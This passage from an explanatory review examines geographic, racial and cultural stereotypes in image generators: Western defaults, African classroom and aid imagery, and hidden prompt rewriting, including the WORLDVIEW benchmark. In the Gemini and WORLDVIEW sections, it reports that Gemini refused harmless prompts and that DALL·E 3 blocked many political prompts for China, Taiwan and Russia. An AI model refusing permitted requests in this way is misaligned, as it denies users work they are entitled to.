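| Asia | 1% | 8% |
| Middle East | 0% | 21% or 27% |

The paper gives both figures for the Middle East. The lower one is probably right, because using 27% would make the column add up to 105%. A version of FLUX.1 also set 99% of the favourably described places in the West. If developers then train a generator to make more appealing pictures, the houses it draws could become more Western even if nobody intends that.

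The researchers also ran the same prompts through a Google image search. About 62% of the favourable places it returned were Western, 30% were Asian and 8% were Middle Eastern, leaving none for Africa. The web therefore has some of this skew, but the generators had much more.

"Western" is a loose label for a street or a town, and Porikli and Porikli don't report how often the labellers agreed. But a difference between 99% and 33% is too large for careless labelling to explain. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also produced Western settings for all of its weddings and 94% of its funerals, from prompts that contained no praise.

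### Big cities and small towns

Even the American default covers only part of America. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025), in *AI's Blind Spots*, had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a fast version of FLUX.1 make 150 street views for "USA", for each of the 50 states and for each state capital. They turned the pictures into vectors with DINOv2, an image-analysis model trained without captions, and compared the sets with the Fréchet distance:

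distance = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term compares the average picture in each set (μ), and the second compares how the pictures vary around that average (Σ). A small distance means the two sets look alike.

When the prompt named a state, both FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion drew recognisable regional differences, such as deserts in the Southwest. But their pictures for "USA" resembled those for only some of the states. For FLUX.1, the distance between the "USA" pictures and a state's pictures was 332 for New Jersey and 2,595 for Hawaii. For Stable Diffusion, it was 414 for Illinois and 3,353 for Arizona. Beneduce and colleagues conclude that "USA" produces a big-city stereotype that leaves out deserts, tropical places and small towns.

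City size can't be the whole explanation. California and Florida, which have some of the country's largest urban areas, were among the five states farthest from FLUX.1's images of the "USA", while the closest capitals were Madison, Raleigh and Jackson. Climate and vegetation probably matter too, since palm trees make a street look different from one in New Jersey.

FLUX.1 gave the small US state capitals of Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European architecture, and Stable Diffusion gave Olympia, Washington, buildings in an ancient Greek style. This is probably because the names resemble those of better-known European places, such as Frankfurt, Montpellier and Olympia in Greece.

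Researchers at Virginia Tech (2026) compared large and small places in and around Virginia. A generator's pictures of Richmond, Virginia Beach and Washington included familiar landmarks and waterfronts. Its picture of Blacksburg, the small town where the university is based, looked generic to Junghwan Kim, the geographer who requested it. According to ScienceBlog's *Small Towns Are Vanishing From AI's Imagination*, the team recruited local residents as judges because residents would notice mistakes that outsiders would miss.

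### Who should judge?

Local residents seem the obvious judges of whether a street looks right, and there is good evidence that outsiders judge differently. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 judgements of pictures from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The pictures showed six kinds of object, including cars and shopfronts, and came from two image generators and the GeoDE photo dataset. One person from each region judged each picture. In one task, they marked the regions where they thought the object and the background could be found.

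Outsiders accepted stereotypes more readily than local raters did. They often judged rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure to be typical of Africa or Southeast Asia when the local rater did not. Local raters were more likely to accept plain pictures, such as a car on a street that could be almost anywhere. In a follow-up survey, a rater in Europe said that African "houses were not developed", and one in Southeast Asia looked for places in Europe that were "classy or elegant".

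Hall and colleagues recommend asking both locals and outsiders, because a picture that only outsiders accept probably contains a stereotype. But their study used very broad regions. A rater anywhere in Africa counted as local for every picture of Africa, though someone in Nairobi may know little about streets in Dakar. Each region also had only 15 to 25 raters, so a few people with unusual views could have affected the results.

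People from the same country also disagree. In the 2023 survey, an average of 81% of a country's participants gave pictures of flags the same score, but only 41% did so for kitchens. In *Back to the Communities*, agreement scores within the Swiss group ranged from 1.00 (perfect) to −0.26 (worse than chance). *CulturalFrames* (2025) reports that raters sometimes noticed different faults in the same picture, or noticed the same fault and scored it differently. Averages hide these differences, so it helps to ask raters for their reasons. Irish participants in *Back to the Communities* rated pictures of families fairly positively, but commented that many of the families had alcoholic drinks.

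Automated scoring is cheaper than asking people but has its own biases. When Basu and colleagues used CLIP to choose which of two pictures better matched a country, its choice matched that of local people 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Hall and colleagues found that CLIP scored generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often stereotyped, higher than real photographs.

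In GeoDiv, Gemini did much better at rating affluence, but it was less reliable at rating how strongly a picture reflected local culture (an average correlation of 0.41 with people's ratings). In countries where it agreed more closely with people, such as Mexico and Japan, real photographs averaged 1.87 out of 5 for local culture, compared with 3.28 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Real places often look less distinctive than their stereotypes, so scoring pictures on local culture may favour stereotyped ones.

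Information about a picture's supposed location can also change how a model rates the picture. In *UrbanFeel* (2025), GPT-4o rated street scenes as less wealthy when told that they were in Paris or Milan, perhaps because ordinary streets look less wealthy than those cities' reputations suggest. A model that recognises a house as Nigerian could similarly raise or lower its rating.

The main problem is that a generator draws only one kind of house, and raters can miss this when they judge pictures one at a time. Nigeria has both run-down houses and villas, so a Nigerian rater could reasonably accept every house from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and every house from FLUX.1. The pattern is visible only in the full set, so a better test would show local raters a full set of generated houses next to a set of real photographs from their country and ask which comes closer to the range of houses they know.

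## Classrooms and children in Africa and Europe

No published study appears to have generated large, matched sets of images of African and European classrooms and recorded what the buildings, equipment and pupils looked like. The closest one measured how far images of classrooms in 12 countries differed from the default classroom, but did not describe them. The rest of the evidence comes from a workshop exercise, a study of Indian names and several tests of aid scenes. This evidence suggests that generators associate African children with schools, poverty and outside help, but it includes more examples than counts.

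### Distance from the default classroom

Naik (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, used DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion to make pictures of everyday places and events, including classrooms and schools. Each prompt had one version that named no country and 12 that each named one, and Naik generated 250 pictures from each version. Naik then used CLIP to convert the pictures into vectors, averaged the vectors for each version, and measured the distance between the average with a country and the average without. A distance of 0 means the two averages are identical.

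| Country in the prompt | Classroom, DALL·E 2 | Classroom, Stable Diffusion | School, DALL·E 2 | School, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Russia | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| United States | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Brazil | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| China | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| India | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Ethiopia | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
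| Nigeria | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Both generators' Nigerian and Ethiopian classrooms differed more from the default than their German and Russian ones did, and the gap was large for Stable Diffusion. Its default classroom was nearly the same as its classrooms in Germany, Russia, the United States and Brazil, so "Western" is too narrow a description. Stable Diffusion seems to have used one standard classroom for much of the world and drawn something different for Nigeria, Ethiopia, India and Papua New Guinea (0.25).

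The distances don't show what differed between the pictures. CLIP's vectors reflect the whole picture, so the pupils' skin colour or uniforms may have mattered as much as bare walls or missing desks. In Naik's sample pictures for "office in Ethiopia", both generators depicted poorer conditions than an image search did, and the classrooms may have looked poor too. But a large distance is not in itself a sign of poverty, since DALL·E 2's Russian universities (0.20) were further from the default than its Nigerian (0.17) or Ethiopian ones (0.19). Naming an African country also didn't always change the pictures much. Stable Diffusion's Nigerian libraries were only 0.02 from the default.

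In October 2023, ChatGPT used DALL·E 3 to respond to "draw a picture of a science classroom", a prompt that names no country. It produced four pictures: a modern room with microscopes and anatomy charts, an early twentieth-century room with wooden benches, a futuristic one with virtual-reality headsets, and an outdoor lesson in a forest. None seemed short of equipment. The pupils had varied backgrounds, but ChatGPT had added that detail to the prompts itself. A request for "a science educator" produced four people in white lab coats. As with DALL·E 2 in 2022, four pictures per prompt are too few to show what DALL·E 3 usually drew.

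For newer generators, the closest evidence is about clothing. Alsudais made 2,060 pictures with DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, covering 206 nationalities and five everyday activities, such as drinking coffee in a coffee shop. People wore traditional clothing in 28.4% of the pictures, and this was disproportionately common for sub-Saharan African nationalities. Each generator made only one picture per nationality and activity, which is enough to compare regions but not individual countries, such as Nigeria and Germany. DALL·E 3 produced no pictures for South Sudan, Sudan or Myanmar.

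### Children with technology

*Back to the Communities*, published in October 2025, includes a more direct example involving children. In March and April 2025, 34 people took part in three two-hour online workshops. They came from countries including Ethiopia, Kenya, Lebanon, Nigeria, South Africa, Switzerland and the UK, and 29 of them considered themselves experts in a relevant subject, such as AI or cultural studies. In groups, they generated pictures with Google's Gemini app, starting with a general prompt and then adding cultural details.

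One series began with the prompt "generate an image of children engaging with technology". The children appeared in what looked like a museum. The participants then asked for African children, and then for a Congolese village. The researchers report that Gemini disproportionately put children from sub-Saharan Africa in schools and often put Western children in places like museums.

The prompts were not matched, however. The first named no place, and none of the three mentioned European children, so the series compares Africa with the default, not with Europe. The last prompt specified a village, so the user had requested a rural scene. The researchers also give no count of the schools or museums.

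Participants disagreed about the picture of the Congolese village. A South African woman said it "reflects day-to-day socio-economic realities in rural Africa". A woman from the UK objected that the African children looked "very regimented", while those in the first picture were doing something less formal. She thought this contrast sent a message, and it reminded her of the pictures that the United Nations and aid charities have long distributed.

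The South African participant compared the picture with life in a village, and it may well be accurate in that respect. The British participant was concerned that, of the two pictures, only one showed children who seemed free to explore. The poverty of many African villages doesn't answer her concern, because children in poor villages also play, and many African children live in cities. But her objection doesn't make the village picture false, and the difference between the prompts explains some of the contrast. Her case would be much stronger if Gemini also put children from a French village in a museum and children from Kinshasa in a school.

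Another participant, from Lebanon, thought the output mirrored existing realities. That is a reasonable defence of a single picture, or of a set that shows many kinds of childhood, but it is less convincing for a generator that repeatedly shows the same kind.

In a later part of the study, members of the research team and 16 other people judged 312 Gemini pictures of eight countries, each person judging their own. The Ugandans found 60% of the pictures of Uganda demeaning, partly because they showed rural areas and poorer people even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. They also feared that the pictures would put tourists off. The Swiss considered every picture of Switzerland stereotyped but none demeaning. They said the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists.

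A cliché therefore seems easier to accept when it is flattering and the country has chosen it. But people of the same nationality can judge the same picture differently. The Nigerian group found only 3% of its pictures demeaning, yet its three members disagreed about a portrait of a Nigerian. The only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning, and the two men did not.

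These percentages are rough, since each country had 39 pictures and three or four judges. Gemini's pictures for similar prompts were also so alike when made within a short time that the researchers suspected the app was reusing earlier results. If so, three pictures for one prompt would provide less information than three independent ones. The researchers also mention American school buses in pictures of other countries, which is a clear Western default, but they don't say how often this occurred.

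### Names and places to study

When generated schools differ between countries, it is hard to separate stereotypes from real differences in wealth. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, used Indian names instead of countries. Caste is a hereditary social ranking in South Asia, and a surname often indicates a person's place in it. The researchers chose 16 names, some with surnames associated with upper castes, some with surnames associated with lower castes, some with surnames found in both, and some with no surname. In December 2025 they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image make 1,536 pictures of people with these names, alone and in pairs, in six areas of life, including education.

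Given a prompt for two people studying in their educational institution, Gemini drew the person with an upper-caste name at a library table with an electronic device. It drew the other, who had no surname, on a bench with a notebook in a sparse, open classroom. Singh and colleagues conclude that Gemini has learned a moral order in which upper-caste people are entitled to comfort and others must make do with what is available.

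The example is striking because the prompt gave both people the same activity, but it is weak evidence about caste. The second name was not a lower-caste name, and Gemini put another person without a surname in what looked like a college classroom. The person in the sparse classroom also had a Christian name, and in another picture Gemini drew them beside fishing boats on the coast of Kerala, a state in southern India, so it may have been responding to religion or region.

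Singh and colleagues interpreted selected pictures closely but published no counts, although their design would allow them. Each name appears in 31 of the 256 education pictures, once alone and twice with each of the other 15 names. One could count the libraries, college classrooms and sparse rooms in each name's 31 pictures to see whether the name consistently changes the place of study.

### Black doctors and white children

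Specifying people's race in a prompt doesn't always prevent stereotypes. In 2023 the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and his colleagues tried to reverse the familiar picture of a white doctor treating Black children. They gave Midjourney 5.1 prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". The results in the table come from Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*.

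| Request | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black African doctors helping white children | Over 350 | Children almost always Black; doctors white in about 22 |
| HIV patients | 150 | 148 Black and 2 white |
| Traditional African healers helping white children | 152 | White men in beads and bold prints in 25; a Black healer with a white child in 1 |

Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, and failed only when a prompt combined them. One explanation is that its training pictures rarely showed the combination. Another is that image generators often attach a description to the wrong person, so "Black African" could have spread from the doctors to the children. A test could measure how often such mix-ups happen without a stereotype involved, for example by prompting for red-haired doctors treating dark-haired children.

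The HIV pictures are better evidence of a stereotype because the example prompt, "HIV patient receiving care", doesn't mention race. Roughly two-thirds of people with HIV live in Africa, so an even mix would be the wrong baseline, but 148 Black patients in 150 pictures is still far more than that share would justify.

In a 2024 follow-up essay for the website The Elephant, the researchers described prompts about the history of slavery. Midjourney drew Black people in 96 of 100 pictures of a "British slave trader" and 81 of 100 of a "British slave owner". It had probably learned to associate the word "slave" with Black people and applied the association to whoever was in the picture. It can't simply have been copying a stereotype of British slave traders, because the pictures reverse the historical roles. Associations with words such as "suffering" and "Africa" could have affected the white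 children in the same way.

Alenichev said the doctor experiment was not a rigorous study. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* pointed out that the experiment used only Midjourney and that other companies were making serious efforts to diversify their output.

### White volunteers from Nano Banana Pro

In December 2025 the Guardian reported similar results from Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro. The newspaper had entered the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times. All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts in the background. Alenichev had noticed the same pattern and was also struck by the logos of real charities, which he had not asked for.

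Google replied that some prompts can challenge its tools' guardrails and that it was committed to improving its safeguards. The reply doesn't explain why such an ordinary request produced white volunteers.

The prompt didn't specify the volunteer's race, so the result can't come from a description applied to the wrong person, as it could in the 2023 experiment. The Guardian's wording may have partly encouraged the result, because "volunteer" and "in Africa" together suggest a visitor from abroad. "A teacher helps children in Kenya" would be a stricter test. The two experiments used different prompts, so they don't show whether generators have improved since 2023, but they do show that the problem isn't limited to Midjourney.

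### Charity photographs as a likely source

In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) discuss Midjourney's pictures for the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", one of which showed an elephant as a doctor supervising children. They attribute such results to films, tourism and humanitarian photography. Films and safari advertisements could explain the elephant, but humanitarian photography is a more likely source of the white helpers, because charities and volunteers have long published pictures of themselves with African children.

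Charity photography could also explain the schools. Charities photograph the classrooms and clinics they raise money for, and a group of pupils facing the camera shows donors what their money has bought. Adding a white volunteer to the group makes it a "white saviour" picture. A generator trained on these photographs could therefore learn both patterns.

Captions probably strengthen the effect, as they may have done with "Latina" and the clay bowls. A charity writing for donors in Europe has good reason to caption a photograph "children in Africa", while a mother in Lagos posting a picture of her daughter with a tablet is more likely to write the girl's name.

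Some evidence supports this explanation. Michigan Public cites a January 2023 analysis of roughly 1,000 photographs from the World Bank and other organisations. It found that the photographs perpetuated biases by showing African people out of context or Black children who looked vulnerable. The charity logos in Nano Banana Pro's images are a stronger clue, since a generator is unlikely to add one to a volunteer's clothes unless it has learned from pictures with such logos.

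Nobody seems to have traced the generated pictures back to their sources. Google and Midjourney keep their training data private, but LAION's collections include each picture's caption and web address. Researchers could use them to count how many pictures captioned "African children" come from charity websites, much as Birhane and colleagues searched for explicit terms alongside "Latina". The school scenes may also come from news photographs, because in places where few families own a computer, children may use one at school, but this would not explain the white volunteers.

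Aid organisations now use generated pictures of their own. Alenichev and colleagues list Amnesty International, Plan International, Charity Right and the World Health Organization (WHO) among them. Such pictures are quick and cheap to make, and organisations don't have to identify a real child or ask for consent. One WHO picture showed a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". The WHO confirmed that the picture came from Midjourney and was part of a set showing children of various ethnicities. It said it had wanted to avoid exposing real children to tobacco or stigmatising them, and agreed that generated pictures can spread stereotypes. If future generators are trained on such pictures, the stereotypes could become even harder to remove.

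Alenichev and colleagues consider better datasets only a short-term fix while so many real photographs show the same scenes, and they call for investment in local photojournalism. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua worked around the problem for one project. He gave Midjourney prompts such as "elegant African man on the runway" and got what he described as "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people". He then gave it about 40 pictures, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, some of which he had edited. Guided by these, Midjourney produced images of older Africans in sumptuous fabrics striding down a catwalk.

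## Hidden rewriting of prompts, as a remedy and as a source of stereotypes

Some products rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI began adding words to prompts in 2022 to make its pictures of people more varied. Later systems used language models to expand prompts into whole scenes. Researchers comparing original and rewritten prompts found that the rewriting also introduced stereotypes, such as snow in Finland and pyramids in Egypt.

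### Extra words in DALL·E 2's prompts

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique that would make DALL·E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was in use. The earlier rate can't have been above 8.3% (1/12), because a rate 12 times as high would exceed 100%, so very few users had called the old pictures diverse. But we can't tell from the ratio how high the later rate was. It could have been 24% (up from 2%) or 96% (up from 8%). The ratio is also based on users' impressions, and a set of pictures can look diverse even if all the menial workers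 in it are women.

Users soon worked out the method. According to Offert and Phan, Andy Baio posted the results of an experiment on the day of the announcement. He had typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black" and "Asian". If OpenAI was adding a word to the end of the prompt, that word would complete the phrase and appear on the sign.

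New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. The prompt "A person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A prompt for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". These were only a few examples, but Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely include coherent text unless the prompt contains it.

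An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that when a prompt described a generic person, the company instructed DALL·E 2 to add a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". Choosing that baseline would make about half of the generated firefighters women, regardless of the share of firefighters who are women in any country.

### From single words to whole scenes

For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, to rewrite vague requests as detailed descriptions for the image generator. Pictures from an early trial had mostly shown young white women, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more varied people.

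OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well their rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step raised it to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the language model, but OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because the extra step made the system slower and more complex. The scores are only meaningful relative to one another, but they suggest that the slower, more complex system would have rewritten prompts much better.

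The company also acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what a user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human. A word meant for one person could also affect another. In one test, a prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the guitarist was described as "Asian", the violinist also looked Asian, although the prompt gave her no ethnicity, but describing him as "African" did not have this effect.

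*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* includes an example from January 2025 in which DALL·E 3's language model rewrote the prompt "a family" as a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black adolescent girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Such a family could exist, but it is an odd default, because most people would expect ethnicity to vary from one family to the next rather than this much within one family.

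Rewriting can also add details unrelated to diversity. For *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril tested three generators in spring 2024 with the names of German candidates for the European Parliament. DALL·E 3 rewrote a German prompt about Hannah Neumann giving a speech so that it began with "A blonde female politician". Programmers using OpenAI's programming interface could read the rewritten prompt, but people using the ordinary app could not.

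OpenAI's diversity instructions did not always work, either. Brookings asked DALL·E for "a successful person" 20 times and got young white men in Western business clothes, usually in an urban office tower. Twenty pictures are enough to show a strong default. Brookings traced the result partly to the detailed prompts the language model wrote.

### Gemini's German soldiers

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people, then paused it about three weeks later. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, one user had asked for an illustration of "a 1943 German Soldier", and Gemini produced racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era uniform. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

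Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product for Gemini, at first defended the general approach. According to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*, he said the variety of people reflected Google's global user base but conceded that "historical contexts have more nuance to them". Some users replied that the problem went beyond historical figures.

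Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave a fuller explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

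Raghavan wrote about "tuning" and did not mention prompt rewriting. Google may have tuned the image generator, the language model that passed requests to it, or that language model's instructions. The episode therefore clearly shows what can go wrong when a correction ignores context, but it is weaker evidence about rewriting. OpenAI's 2022 rule could have led to the same mistake, since "a 1943 German soldier" specifies neither race nor gender.

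Google took months to bring pictures of people back, according to Futurism's *Has Google really done its homework?*.

### The cost in historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a plain request for diversity distorts history. They had GPT-4o propose historical events and groups of participants, then used Wikipedia to label the participants' race or gender, which gave them 756 cases. Two volunteers checked 130 of these and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

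The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to depict each group, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then sorted the faces into two genders or seven racial categories. Adding such phrases reduced accuracy by 11.03% on average.

| Request to DALL·E 3 | Racial groups correctly shown or left out | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
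| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same phrase, plus historical facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The last column converts the published percentages into a number of groups out of seven. Even without the added phrase, the pictures included more racial groups than history did. Mistakes by the face-sorting software probably account for some of that. DALL·E 3's rewriting may account for more. It also applies to prompts that programmers send directly, so the first row is not free of diversity instructions. The gender results are less reliable because, for one of the phrases, the paper gives the same four scores for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

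For the last row, Wan and colleagues had a language model retrieve facts about the participants from Wikipedia and add them to the request, which more than made up for the loss in accuracy. The trade-off therefore seems to come largely from instructions that ignore the subject of the picture, and a product that looks up the subject first could avoid much of it.

### Arguments for and against the correction

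The case for correcting a generator's defaults rests on the stereotypes in its uncorrected pictures. A Washington Post investigation, described in a press report reposted on downes.ca, found that the prompt "a productive person" produced only white people, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced people who looked non-white. Developers can change rewriting instructions without retraining the generator, whereas reweighting the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, requires retraining. Adding words to prompts can also be effective, as when Basu and colleagues widened the range of wealth shown in pictures of India.

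Some critics considered the correction superficial. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that OpenAI's technique was "a sticking plaster" that left the underlying culture unchanged. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI had fixed "the user" instead of the model, and regarded the technique as mainly self-serving because it hid the problem just as DALL·E 2 was becoming a commercial product. The generator's associations did remain in place, but viewers see only its pictures. Glickman and Sharot's experiment suggests that skewed pictures can influence whom people imagine in a job, so even a superficial correction could prevent some of that harm.

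Hiding the rewriting is harder to defend than the rewriting itself. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the public can't judge a model's quality or its inherited bias without knowing how the company has modified it. A user who sees a diverse set of firefighters may conclude that the model has no bias, and one who gets the wrong kind of picture can't tell which words to change. Showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them edit it would answer most of this objection while still correcting for bias.

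Critics from different political camps have also objected on grounds of accuracy. The Verge wrote that some of Gemini's pictures "were essentially erasing the history of race and gender discrimination". A US executive order of July 2025 (GovInfo, 2025) criticised an unnamed model for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It said that developers had trained the model to put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, and it told federal agencies not to buy such models. Gemini's pictures were false, though Raghavan's account describes an oversight rather than a decision to rank diversity above accuracy.

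This is a strong argument against applying one rule to every prompt, but a much weaker one against varying the people in pictures of "a doctor", because that prompt has no single correct answer. One user who had posted the images of German soldiers made the same distinction, saying that it was good to portray diversity "in certain cases" but that Gemini lacked nuance.

### How WORLDVIEW scores a rewritten prompt

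Rewriting prompts affects how generators depict countries, as well as race and gender, which were the subject of the debate over Gemini. In September 2026 *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* presented WORLDVIEW, a set of prompts for testing this. It starts with 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas, including housing, politics and leisure. Each prompt also has 31 versions that name a place and are translated into a language spoken there, such as an Italian prompt for a living room in Italy. With the originals, this gives 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

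They sent all of them to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 (January 2025), Google's Imagen 4 (March 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 (April 2026), all three of which let programmers read the rewritten prompts. They had also planned to test xAI's generator, but around March 2026 xAI stopped revealing its rewritten prompts.

The first measure, the markedness score, shows how far naming a place moves the rewritten prompt from the default. A program converts each rewritten prompt into a vector, much as CLIP does with pictures, and the score is

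markedness = 1 − cosine similarity(rewrite with no place, rewrite with a place)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the rewrite of "a living room" becomes (3, 4), the American version (4, 3) and the Finnish version (5, 0). Each vector has a length of 5, so the cosine similarity between the default rewrite and the American version is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the American markedness is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. For Finland, the similarity is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60, and the markedness is 0.40. The score for a place is its average markedness over all its prompts.

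High markedness isn't necessarily a fault, because a Finnish living room should differ from an American one. The researchers therefore added a flattening score to show whether the language model inserts the same few words into prompts on unrelated subjects:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

They first identified each place's distinctive words, which a system often added for that place but rarely for others. Prevalence is the share of these words among all the different words added for that place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

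Suppose a language model adds 1,000 different words to the Swiss prompts and 180 of them are distinctive. The prevalence is then 0.18. If 238 of the 280 prompts contain at least one of the top words, such as "alps", "chalet" or "snow", the spread is 0.85. The flattening score is the average of the two, about 0.52. A place with a prevalence of 0.30 and top words in only 84 of 280 prompts would score 0.30.

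The researchers wrote that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, and that they chose an ordinary average to penalise places that are high on one and low on the other, but an ordinary average does not do this. Despite its low prevalence, the invented Swiss example scores higher than a place with 0.50 on both parts. A geometric mean (the square root of the two parts multiplied together) would reverse that order, giving Switzerland 0.39 and the other place 0.50. The spread alone is easier to interpret, since it directly shows how often the same words turn up.

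### Snow for Finland, pyramids for Egypt

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, scoring 0.21 to 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finnish-language prompts for Finland had the highest markedness, reaching 0.47 with DALL·E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored almost as high.

An American or English-speaking default fits these results better than a Western one, since Finland is a Western country. Language may also explain part of the ranking. DALL·E 3 and Imagen translated every prompt into English as they rewrote it, while GPT-Image returned 52.6% of its rewrites in other languages, which the researchers then machine-translated. Each translation could move a prompt away from the English default. But Germany scored low, so a prompt in another language doesn't have to end up far from that default.

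Flattening was highest for Switzerland and the Nordic countries. All three Swiss versions (German, French and Italian) scored above 0.48 in every system, and Swedish-language prompts for Finland reached 0.55 with GPT-Image. For the Swiss and Nordic places, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average flattening.

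| Place and language | Distinctive words, DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake | nordic, snowy, winter | pine, nordic, snow |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx | pyramid, palm, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm |
| Mexico, Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero | mural, tacos, cactus | mariachi, tacos, sombrero |
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle | suburban, porch, autumn | cab, suburban, brownstone |

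The rewritten prompts can add national stereotypes that fit the subject oddly. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL·E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. Its rewrite for a person doing sports in Egypt described a runner by the Nile with the pyramids in the background. GPT-Image put a Finnish lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings.

The systems are wrong to add winter scenery to pictures of Finnish politics, advertising and family life, even though Finland has long winters and no single snowy picture is wrong. The United States has clichés too, such as eagles and picket fences, but the systems add them to fewer kinds of pictures.

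The researchers, who came from several countries, decided which words were stereotypes without asking groups of residents in each place. Finns or Egyptians might therefore object to some of the words and accept others. The 31 pairings include only one place in sub-Saharan Africa, Cameroon, which limits how much they can explain about the African dishes and classrooms in earlier studies.

The systems also differed in which prompts they blocked. DALL·E 3 blocked 72% of the political prompts for mainland China, 66% for Taiwan and 50% for Russia, but under 17% for the English-speaking places. Imagen produced a picture for every prompt.

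### Testing whether rewriting causes the clichés

A stereotyped rewrite does not prove that rewriting caused the stereotype in the picture, because the image generator might have drawn the same thing from the original prompt. To isolate the effect of rewriting, the researchers used two open generators that do no rewriting, FLUX.2 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. They gave each one the original English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, then GPT-Image's rewrites of them, and kept all other settings the same.

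A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers counted words in the descriptions. The table lists some of the words that became significantly more common with FLUX.2.

| Place | Word in the description | Pictures from original prompts | Pictures from rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in the Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | decker (as in a double-decker bus) | 5.5% | 16.1% |
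| Australia | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

Stable Diffusion XL gave similar results for Britain, where "union" rose from 2.2% to 18.2%. Since the generator and the subject were the same in each comparison, the rewriting must have caused these changes. The British flag appeared in two-fifths of the pictures of ordinary subjects, which is a large effect.

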